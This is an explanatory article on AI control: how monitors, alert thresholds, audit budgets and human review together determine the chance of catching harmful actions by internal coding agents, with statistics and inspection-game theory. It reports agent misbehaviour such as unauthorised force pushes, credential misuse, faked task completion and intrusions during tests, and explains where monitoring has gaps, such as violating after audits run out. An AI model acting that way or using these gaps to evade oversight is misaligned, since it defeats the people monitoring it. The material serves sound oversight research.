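# Raising alert thresholds and cutting audit budgets in AI control protocols

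## How monitors, alert thresholds and human audits work together

AI control is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to use an AI system without having to trust it. A control protocol is a set of procedures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system turns out to be untrustworthy. In many protocols, a monitor, usually another AI model, gives each of the system's actions a suspicion score, with higher scores for more suspicious actions. The protocol flags actions that score at or above a chosen number, the alert threshold. People then audit some of the flagged actions, examining each one to decide whether it is harmful. The audit budget is the number of audits they can do in a given period with the staff, time and money available.

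The alert threshold and the audit budget are separate from the monitor. Typically, the threshold is a value in a configuration file and the budget is a matter of staffing. A company with an excellent monitor can still catch very little if the threshold is too high or nobody has time to read the flags.

AI companies now use such arrangements on the coding agents that work for their own engineers. These are AI models that edit files, run commands and submit changes to the company's code with little supervision between steps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the usual design and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known at the time to have published information about theirs. Google DeepMind published a plan for monitoring its internal agents in June 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) cite that plan in *We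 Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* as a sign of how costly monitoring is becoming, even for a rich company.

### One action, from execution to response

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent's changes conflict with other people's, and it decides to force-push, overwriting the main copy of the shared code with its own version. This could be a clumsy shortcut or a way of slipping in a flaw. The example is realistic, since Anthropic listed attempted force pushes in its February 2026 risk report among the rare, somewhat security-sensitive things its model Claude Opus 4.6 did, along with using login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

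The command may first have to get past a permission check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a command that isn't on the user's allowed list usually waits for the user to approve it. Anthropic considers this a weak safeguard because nearly every command is harmless, so users stop looking closely and will probably approve a bad command that seems relevant to the task. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can have a second AI agent review actions instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off space where the agent needs no permission. The reviewing agent looked at the other 720 and refused seven.

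Most of the monitoring that concerns us happens after an action such as the force push has gone through. This is called offline monitoring, because the monitor works from a record of what the agent has already done. At OpenAI the review arrives about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), and by then the company may already have merged the agent's change. Companies accept the delay partly because they can undo many harmful actions, and partly because catching even one shows that they have a model they cannot trust.

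The monitor now scores the force push, and the threshold determines whether that score triggers a flag. Two rates describe how well the monitor and threshold work together. The detection rate is the fraction of scored harmful actions that the monitor flags at a given threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of scored harmless actions that it flags at the same threshold. For example, in *Truthgate* (2026), an experiment on coding agents that sometimes cheated on their tasks, an AI judge with the full record of each run flagged all 55 runs with cheating and 5 of the 202 honest ones. That is a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, measured over whole runs rather than single actions. Three of the five false alarms were reactions to the agent bending its code to fit a faulty task, and the other two were reactions to it trying to install a software package.

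A flag does not always lead to human review. In February 2026 Anthropic's monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week. A second, cheaper model filtered out the common kinds of false alarm, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The force push counts as audited in the proper sense if its transcript is among those 20.

The auditor can still misjudge an action. The reviewer hit rate is the fraction of audited harmful actions that the auditor recognises as harmful, and it is below 100% wherever people dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem in the checking of training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

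The last step is the response, which for a single force push may only mean restoring the old code. Anthropic's staff put more effort into large problems, and may set up a task force for them, than into rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. The company has not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations would expose a model that was hiding its aims. If the monitor checks an action before it runs, the response can be immediate. After incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human.

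### Coverage, alert threshold and audit share

The force push could have gone unnoticed at several points even if the monitor made no mistakes. The first is coverage, the fraction of actions the monitor scores. Scoring takes computing power, so companies score only a sample. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors received 25% of the action-taking traffic from the most common agent tools and 0.2% of certain other internal traffic. These percentages understate coverage, because a sampled exchange includes much of the session's earlier history, but gaps remain.

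Monitoring coverage can also be lost by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts with a newer model and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. The classifiers themselves were not faulty. They screen people's requests rather than an agent's actions, but a coding monitor could be disabled in the same way.

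Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means missing some harmful actions that scored in the same range. In a pipeline with several stages, the threshold is not always one visible number. In April 2026, Anthropic's second-stage filter discarded 95% of the flags from one of its monitors, so the filter was in effect part of the threshold.

Audit share, the fraction of flagged actions that people audit, depends on the audit budget and the number of flags. If people read 20 of 10,000 flagged actions in full, the share is one in 500. The share can fall without a budget cut, because more agents doing more work will produce more flags for the same few readers. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), and about 50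 cases a week went to human reviewers. Anthropic had given roughly the same number of weekly cases in April. In the six months to August, Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's measured research work to leading 26%, so the activity behind those 50 cases has very probably grown.

People confuse these settings because a reassuring figure for one seems to describe the whole system. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that figure measures only coverage and would be the same if the threshold were so high that the monitor never flagged anything. Audit share can also mislead, because if a company raises its threshold and keeps the same auditors, they can review a larger share of the alerts even though more harmful actions go unflagged.

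All of this can change while the monitor's code, weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and test scores stay the same. Developers test a monitor by running it on examples known to be harmful or harmless. Some test scores measure only how reliably the monitor ranks harmful examples above harmless ones, which doesn't require a threshold. Others depend on a threshold that the developers choose. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written code, gives all its headline results at a setting with few false positives, because false accusations are harmful. It also reports that the false-alarm rate for the worst-served programming language was about ten times the overall rate, so the same threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates on different material. If someone later moves the threshold in the live system, the published result still correctly describes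 the test, and an inspector who repeats the test will get the same numbers and find nothing wrong.

Anthropic has described a mild version of this in its own pipeline, where it regularly updated the second-stage filters without evaluating how the updates changed the share of harmful actions that reached human review. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of output they monitor, the fraction of planted attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, because the monitor's detection rate doesn't measure the later stages. Studies of AI control generally report safety at a chosen audit budget, and their figures hold only for that budget.

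### Why anyone would change them

Too many false alarms are a good reason to loosen a setting. They make people careless, as the approval prompts in Claude Code did, and beyond some point they make people turn the safeguard off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users who were tired of constant approval requests switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Their automatic reviewer stops a session for human approval about 200 times less often. It misses some actions that a person would have wanted to stop, but it is safer than no check, if that is the realistic alternative. This argument is serious and applies to thresholds in general.

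Cost and delay also create pressure to check less. Srikumar and Nguyen cite evidence that real-time classifiers raise the cost of running a model by more than 20% when they check its output, and that analysts who handle alerts in corporate security centres have a burnout rate of 71%. Human attention is probably a harder limit than cost or delay. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of developers who use coding agents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

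Other motives serve the company, or a team within it, at the expense of safety. Flags slow work down, which delays products and reduces revenue. A confirmed flag can be worse for the company, which may then have to investigate, pause something or tell the public. Anthropic accepted such a delay in spring 2026, when it was creating training environments faster than its staff could judge the flagged ones. Rather than loosen the criteria for a flag, it froze all changes to those environments for about a month, and in that time flagged over 10% of the ones in use. A company under more commercial pressure, or with managers who would rather not know about problems, might have loosened the criteria, and no test of the monitor would have revealed that decision.

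In practice the motives blend. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company and described how its controls could weaken without any component failing. In their account, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, which may be useless or may be there for an event that has not happened yet. Exceptions to permissions pile up, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agent all push towards weaker controls, and each change looks sensible when it is made. Replacing the agent with a newer model has a similar effect overnight, because the old threshold suited the old model's behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and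 did not observe such drift inside a company, so their account describes only what could plausibly happen. It does suggest why outsiders would find intentions hard to judge, since "reduce false positives" would be the stated reason for both an honest adjustment and a dishonest one.

### The parties with a stake

The team running the agents wants to work without interruption. The safety staff want to catch harmful actions, but they also have to deal with the queue of flags, so they have a reason to want fewer of them. The company's leadership pays for the auditors and is responsible for both the schedule and any accidents. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the safety staff, the leadership, and the platform and security teams jointly set the alert thresholds and most of the other rules for the agents. The same researchers examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and found who enforces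 several such policies but not who writes them, though someone inside the companies may well have that job.

A customer, such as a bank that uses agents to take on new clients (an example from Srikumar and Nguyen), pays for the logging and extra computing and also suffers if a harmful action gets through. Outside evaluators want enough access to judge whether the AI company's assurances are true, and so far they get it on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had access to nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It had less access for a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the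 review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Finally, regulators act for people who have no other say. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Carlucci and colleagues point out that current rules generally do not require companies to disclose operating figures, such as how thresholds have drifted or how review capacity compares with the volume of code. They propose that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence, because the details would also help an attacker.

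A party has some power over a monitor if it can change the monitor's settings, see its flags, or demand an explanation when someone else changes the settings. With an internal monitor, the company alone may hold all these powers. When several parties share them, they may want different settings. An engineering team and a regulator could have different but legitimate views on the right threshold, and a single stream of alerts can only have one. An outside party could technically receive the same scores and apply a lower threshold of its own, but someone would have to pay for its auditors and agree to show it the transcripts.

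Control over the settings can also be split unintentionally. If the safety team chooses the threshold and leadership sets the number of auditors, cutting auditors leaves the safety team with more flags than it can read, and the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The log will then record a technical adjustment by the safety team, even though leadership's budget decision caused it.

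## How the chance of catching a harmful action depends on the settings

The chance of catching a harmful action such as the force push is the product of the four rates already introduced:

chance of a catch = coverage × detection rate at the threshold × audit share × reviewer hit rate

Suppose a company scores 90% of its agents' actions, its monitor flags half of the harmful ones, staff audit a quarter of the flags, and they recognise 80% of the harmful actions they audit. The company catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 9%, of harmful actions. Halving any of the four rates halves the result, and a low rate limits how much improving the others can help. A perfect monitor would raise the 9% only to 18%, because three quarters of the flags would still go unread. If Anthropic's researcher had drawn 20 transcripts at random from a week's 10,000 flags, the chance of catching any given harmful action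 would have been at most 0.2%, so the way the 20 are chosen matters a great deal.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate applies to the harmful actions that reached that stage. Coverage of 99% does not help catch a harmful action on an unmonitored platform. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the audit share understates the chance that a harmful action is reviewed, because harmful actions tend to score higher.

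The formula also omits timing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. By that standard, all 17 of the paper's monitor configurations did poorly on attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests. Offline monitoring could hardly meet that standard, so a "catch" here means only that someone discovers the harmful action, even if the harm is already complete.

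### The trade-off curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts where both rates are zero, with a threshold so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends where both are 100%. The company can move along the curve by changing the threshold, or raise the curve by improving the monitor. A monitor that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 has only ten useful thresholds, though averaging several scores for each action, as Pramod and colleagues do, gives finer steps.

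Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUC. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. This definition doesn't involve a threshold, so moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

Another problem with the AUC is that it averages over false-alarm rates from zero to 100%, and almost none of that range is usable. If agents take 100,000 harmless actions a week, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 10,000 false alarms. Pramod and colleagues avoid this averaging by treating human review capacity as a limit on the false-alarm rate and measuring how much a monitor detects within that limit. Their limit is 10%, which suits a benchmark but would overwhelm most review teams.

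### A worked example

This example assumes that a monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its scores for harmful actions follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Agents take 100,000 actions a week, nearly all harmless. To isolate the effects of the alert threshold and the audit budget, the example also assumes that the monitor scores every action and that auditors never misjudge what they read. Real auditors do make mistakes, so the real chance of catching a harmful action would be lower.

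Holding false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, since 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. A harmful action reaches this threshold if it scores at least 0.33 standard deviations above the mean for harmful actions, which happens 37% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3.09 cuts false alarms to 0.1%, but only 14% of harmful actions reach it. Flags fall by 90% and detections by just over 60%.

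If the company audits only a random fifth of the flags, the chance of catching a harmful action falls from 37% to 7% at the lower threshold and from 14% to under 3% at the higher one.

| False-alarm rate | Flags a week | Audits a week | Chance of catching one harmful action | Chance of at least one catch in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | all | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | all | 14% | 52% |
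| 1% | about 1,000 | 200, at random | 7% | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 20, at random | 3% | 13% |

The last column matters because a single catch can be enough to expose an untrustworthy model. If each attempt is caught independently with probability p, the chance of at least one catch in five attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. With both changes in place, a model that would probably have been caught within five attempts will probably get away with all five.

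Treating the attempts as independent probably overstates the chance of catching one, because an agent that repeats the same trick will get much the same score each time, and if the monitor misses it once, it may well miss it five times. Gao gives limits that apply when nothing is known about how the attempts are related. The chance of catching at least one of n attempts is at least p, the chance of catching a single attempt, and at most n × p or 100%, whichever is smaller. For five attempts, the range is just under 3% to 14% under the loosest settings in the table and 37% to 100% under the strictest, so the 90% figure, which assumes independence, is much less certain than it looks.

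The AUC is 0.92 in every row of the table. It would still round to 0.92 even if the monitor caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1%, the range that matters, because that range is such a narrow part of the graph.

One monitor in Gao's tests detected far less than its AUC suggested. It used a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.92, the same as in the worked example, where a 5% false-alarm rate would give a detection rate of 64%. But at the threshold Gao had set in advance to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The comparison is inexact because the AUC came from ranking single attempts, while the detection count covers cases of up to ten attempts each.

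A monitor with a lower AUC can perform better at a particular threshold. In another of Gao's tests, a version of a monitor trained specifically for low false-alarm rates had an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original. But at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it detected 81% of the target cases, compared with 78% for the original, and raised fewer false alarms. The test was exploratory, and a similar attempt aimed at 5% false alarms made detection worse, so the result does not show that this kind of training reliably improves monitors.

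### When a higher threshold is the right choice

Raising the threshold can improve the chance of catching a harmful action, with the same monitor and staff, if the company can't audit every flag. Suppose it can audit only 200 actions a week. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it has 1,000 flags, and auditing a random fifth of them gives a 7% chance of a catch. If it raises the threshold to 2.88, so that only about 200 actions are flagged, and audits them all, the chance rises to 19%.

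In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a general version of this result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a case were harmful than if it were harmless. Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags the cases with the highest ratios has the highest detection rate. In the worked example, the ratio for a score x is e^(2x − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1, about 14 at the lower threshold of 2.33 and about 65 at the higher one of 3.09. Because the ratio always rises with the score, auditing the 200 highest-scoring actions gives the highest detection rate possible with 200 audits. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out the full version of the lemma, which allows a random choice among cases exactly at the cutoff. This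 is useful when scores are coarse and, say, 600 actions tie for the last 100 audits.

The ROC curve shows the same result. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), points out that choosing at random between two settings of a detector gives results on the straight line between their two points on the curve. Auditing a random fifth of the flags is equivalent to using the current threshold a fifth of the time and flagging nothing the rest of the time, so it puts the company a fifth of the way along the line from the origin to its current point. A good detector's curve lies above that line, so there is always a higher threshold that requires the same number of audits and catches more harmful actions.

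With 200 audits a week, the threshold should rise to 2.88, where it produces 200 flags. Raising it further to 3.09 would produce only 100 flags, so half the audits would go unused and the chance of catching a harmful action would drop from 19% to 14%. If reviewers already start with the highest-scoring actions, raising the threshold to 2.88 doesn't improve that chance, because they would audit the same 200 actions anyway.

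The smaller budget causes all of the remaining drop, from 37% to 19%. Cutting audits by 80% roughly halves the catch rate if reviewers audit the highest-scoring actions, but lowers it by 80% if they choose at random. Even 20 audits a week would catch 6% of harmful actions if they went to the top 20 scores, twice the figure in the last row of the table. The first audits catch the most, so each further cut loses more per audit removed than the one before. This is a fair argument for a small budget, provided that the company's monitor does give harmful actions the highest scores.

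Some monitors are little better than random selection when the audit budget is small. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked at false successes, in which an agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. If people reviewed only the 10% of runs that scored highest, they would see 72% of the false successes with a small statistical detector, 13% with the strongest AI judge, and about 10% with random selection. Half the runs flagged by the statistical detector were false alarms.

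Ranking can also fail when the same suspects keep coming back. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considered security screening in which officers may stop the same person many times. Suppose one of N people is the culprit, person i is the culprit with probability pᵢ, and each screening picks person i with probability qᵢ. The average number of screenings needed to find the culprit is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone. If officers screen in proportion to suspicion, so that qᵢ equals pᵢ, every term is 1 and the sum is N, the same as if they picked people uniformly at random. Knowing who is suspicious gives them no advantage because they keep stopping the same innocent people. Press showed that the average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

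Auditors look at a given action only once, but a harmless job that scored high every night could take up one of the 200 audit places each time. Keeping a record of what people have already cleared would prevent this. Filters that discard familiar false alarms do roughly the same thing, but they may also discard a harmful action that resembles those false alarms.

### What random audits are for

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only if scores rank actions correctly, and the people relying on a monitor can't assume that. The harmful actions that matter most may be unlike anything in the test set, or may look like ordinary work. If some of them score exactly like harmless ones, auditing the top 200 of 100,000 actions catches 0.2% of them, the same as auditing 200 at random. If they score lower than harmless actions, random auditing catches more, but still only 0.2%.

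Random audits are mainly useful for estimating how many harmful actions go unflagged. Auditing only the highest-scoring actions shows how many flags were correct, but not how many harmful actions scored below the threshold. The staff could find two harmful actions a week for a year without knowing whether those were most of the total or a hundredth of it.

Tax authorities have long faced this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample of about 15,000 a year, drawn from within income and other groups, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) used data from those random audits for 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Always auditing the returns with the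 highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, against $12.7 million for random selection, but it gave a biased estimate of average underpayment across the population, off by 16%.

A mixed method did almost as well on revenue, with $41.5 million. It favoured risky returns but gave every return a known, nonzero chance of selection. To correct for the uneven selection, the estimate counted a return with a one-in-a-hundred chance as 100 returns. Averaged over 20 runs, the estimate was off by only 0.4%. Single estimates had a standard deviation of 31%, about twice that of purely random selection, so any one run was often well off.

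The same arrangement would only slightly lower a monitoring team's chance of catching a harmful action. In the worked example, the chance falls from 19% to 18% when 20 of the 200 weekly audits go to a random sample and the other 180 go to the highest scores.

Those 20 random audits a week may be too few to measure how often AI agents take harmful actions, because such actions are presumably far rarer than tax errors. If a year of random audits, 1,040 in all, found no harmful actions, the company could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 290 of every 100,000 actions were harmful. If it chose all 200 of its weekly audits at random and still found none in a year, that limit would fall to about 29. Neither result would rule out a rate of ten in every 100,000.

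Below-threshold testing means auditing a sample of cases that scored just under the threshold, where a miss is more likely. In the example, 18% of all harmful actions score between 2.33 and 2.88, along with only about 800 harmless ones. If there were ten harmful actions a week, about one in 440 actions in that band would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Sampling the band therefore finds misses over 20 times as fast as sampling from all actions, but it gives no information about harmful actions with very low scores. Planted attacks can provide some of that information, because the number planted is known, but they only test for harms that someone thought of. Random audits also have the advantage that an agent cannot avoid them by keeping its score down, which may affect what the agent tries.

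### Rare harm and false alarms

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare harmful actions are. If ten of the week's 100,000 actions are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms and fewer than four correct flags, or one correct flag in 270. Raising the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.1% improves that to one in 74, but it also reduces the number of harmful actions flagged from almost four a week to between one and two.

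People tend to overlook how rare harmful actions are and assume that an accurate detector's alarms are mostly right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logged a million records and suffered two break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

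The detection rate affects the share of alarms that are real much less than the false alarm rate does. With false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless events, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such systems was their ability to avoid false alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for break-ins were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

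The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on how often agents misbehave. This is easy to miss in papers on AI agents, because researchers need plenty of bad behaviour to study. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on a set of agent runs of which 8.1% had gone rogue. Its best monitor, an AI judge, detected 95.4% of the rogue runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but that rate would be alarming for agents doing routine engineering work. If one run in 1,000 went rogue, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct at the same threshold. At one in 10,000, about one alert in 600 would be correct. Pramod and colleagues decline to report F1, a popular score that combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, because it depends on how common misuse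 is in the test set.

The detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on the base rate in this way, so they are the right test figures to use in the catch formula, if the test measured them well at the threshold the company uses.

### Too few cases in the tail

Measuring them well is hard because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a test set has very few cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the same two bell curves as in the worked example. They drew 1,000 cases, half from each curve, and set the threshold at the lowest score that kept false alarms in the sample to 5%. They repeated this 1,000 times, and only about half of the thresholds kept the actual false-alarm rate below 5%.

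To be safer, a developer can set the threshold higher than the sample seems to require. The most cautious choice is the highest score that any harmless test case received. The false-alarm rate will still exceed the developer's limit, α, if the sample contains nothing from the top α of harmless scores, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ for n independent cases. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5%, which takes 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

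Harmless cases are usually easier to collect than examples of serious harm, so the number of harmful examples limits how precisely anyone can estimate the detection rate. Suppose a developer has 38 of them, as Gao did. In the worked example, about 14 would score above the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 22% to 54%. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about five would score above the threshold, and the interval would run from 4% to 28%. One of Gao's monitors detected two of the 38 at its 5% setting, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 18%. If a company multiplied such a rate by its audit share, its estimate of how much it catches would have the same thirtyfold range.

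A monitor's detection rate at one alert threshold isn't enough to calculate its rate at a stricter one, because the answer also depends on the shape of the tail. In the worked example, the monitor catches 37% of harmful actions at a 1% false alarm rate and 14% at 0.1%. If detection at 1% stayed at 37% but the harmful scores were twice as spread out, detection at 0.1% would be 24%. If they were half as spread out, it would be 3%. All three monitors have the same detection rate at the 1% threshold, where the developer tested them. With a few dozen harmful cases, of which a handful lie in the tail, there is no good way to tell which of the three the company has.

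More test cases narrow the interval, but they don't correct for differences between the cases used to set a monitor's threshold and the cases it later runs on. Gao set monitors' thresholds on one group of tasks to keep false alarms under 10%, but on a separate group the rates were between 18.7% and 20%. For one of these monitors, Gao calculated that an overshoot that large would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the two groups of tasks must have differed. In a live system, twice the expected false alarms would mean twice the queue. A team that audited at random on a fixed budget would then audit half the share of the queue it had planned to, even though no one had changed a setting.

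Measuring a detection rate of 14% to within three percentage points takes about 500 independent harmful test cases. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases, because a monitor that misses the first is likely to miss the rest. One of Gao's tests, on agents that operate a website, had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold, and even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and recorded the resulting zero false alarms as a refusal to decide, because a monitor that flags nothing cannot raise a false alarm.

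## What game theory says about audit rates and secret changes

The catch formula treats the number of harmful actions as fixed. But if the audited party chooses its behavior and knows something about the audits, that number also depends on the settings. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency began funding studies of how to inspect countries that had signed treaties.

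In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules that it might gain by breaking. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a period or a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. By 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, it had spread to auditing, insurance and pollution control. The survey treats inspection as an extension of Neyman–Pearson statistical testing in which an opponent decides whether there is a violation to detect.

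### The rate at which audits deter

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves the simplest case. The inspectee gets nothing for obeying the rules, gains d from a violation that the inspector misses, and loses b from one that the inspector catches. If the inspector catches a violation with probability p, the violation is worth (1 − p)d − pb on average, so the inspectee obeys when p is above d/(b + d).

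Suppose a violator gains 1 if missed and loses 9 if caught. Violating then has a positive expected gain only if the chance of being caught is below 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. At a 12% chance, the expected gain is 0.88 − 1.08, or −0.20, so the inspectee obeys. At 8%, it is 0.92 − 0.72, or +0.20, so the inspectee breaks the rules at every opportunity. Cutting the chance from 12% to 8% therefore raises successful violations from zero to 92 per 100 opportunities. If the inspectee broke the rules at every opportunity in both cases, the rise would only be from 88 to 92.

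Suppose the stakes are the same in the earlier worked example. If people audited every flag, the chance of a catch was above 10% at both thresholds, so raising the threshold would not have weakened deterrence. If they audited only a random fifth of flags, the chance was below 10% at both, so neither threshold would deter this violator.

Real inspectees have different stakes, so a cut in the audit rate would change the behaviour of only some of them. Going from 12% to 8% affects those who would lose between about 7 and 11.5 times what they stand to gain. Where many people or systems are under audit, overall behaviour therefore changes gradually as the rate falls, rather than reversing suddenly, and how quickly it changes depends on how many of them are in that range.

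### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

So far the inspector's audit rate has been fixed. If the inspector can choose it each time, and audits cost money, universal obedience can't last. When everyone obeys, the inspector saves money by not auditing, but then people gain by breaking the rules. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

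Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine. The share travelling without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so, oddly, it doesn't depend on the fare. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and checks that cost 1.50 each (invented figures), inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2.5% would travel without a ticket.

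The inspector can do better by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Michael Maschler showed this in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the result. Suppose the inspectee has stakes of 1 and 9, and an audit costs the company 1 and always finds a violation. The company loses 100 from a missed violation and 20, plus the cost of the audit, from a caught one. Without a commitment, the company audits 10% of the time and the inspectee violates one time in 80, just often enough to justify an audit. The company loses an average of 1.25 per action. If it commits to the same 10%, the inspectee obeys every time and the company's average loss falls to 0.10, the cost of the audits.

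At an audit rate of exactly 10%, the inspectee has no reason to prefer obeying. But the company could commit to a rate slightly above 10%, and the inspectee would then prefer to obey.

The company announces the audit rate but keeps secret which actions it will audit. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides each time whether to inspect, with odds that the inspectee can verify. Deciding at random each time matters because an inspectee who can count inspections learns when they have run out. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for ten periods, and the stakes are again 1 and 9. The best plan gives each of the first nine periods a one in 19 chance of inspection and the last period a ten in 19 chance. Even under this plan, an inspectee who waits for the inspection and breaks the rules afterwards succeeds 47% of the time. An audit team that visibly uses up its monthly budget by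 the 20th has the same weakness.

An inspector can also announce an alert threshold. In another of Avenhaus's models, the inspector's test raises false alarms, which hurt both sides. If the inspector can only choose between running the test and skipping it, some violation remains. If the inspector instead publishes a false-alarm rate and always runs the test, the best choice is the lowest rate that still deters violation, and the inspectee obeys. With the two bell curves of the worked example and every flag audited, a threshold of about 3.28 would deter the violator with stakes of 1 and 9 while producing only about 50 flags a week. So if deterrence were the company's only aim and it knew the violator's stakes, it could justify a much higher threshold than it would choose for detection.

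### Why the promise is hard to keep

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, point out that an audit policy a tax authority announces in advance will usually stop being the best one once the returns have arrived. Taxpayers expect the authority to depart from it, so the announcement becomes an "empty threat". Their model therefore leaves out the announcement. Taxpayers report, and the authority then chooses the audits that bring in the most revenue after costs. McCubbin (2004), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review for the US Treasury, concludes from the wider literature that society does best when the authority can commit to a policy, but that once people have filed honest returns, auditing them costs money and finds nothing.

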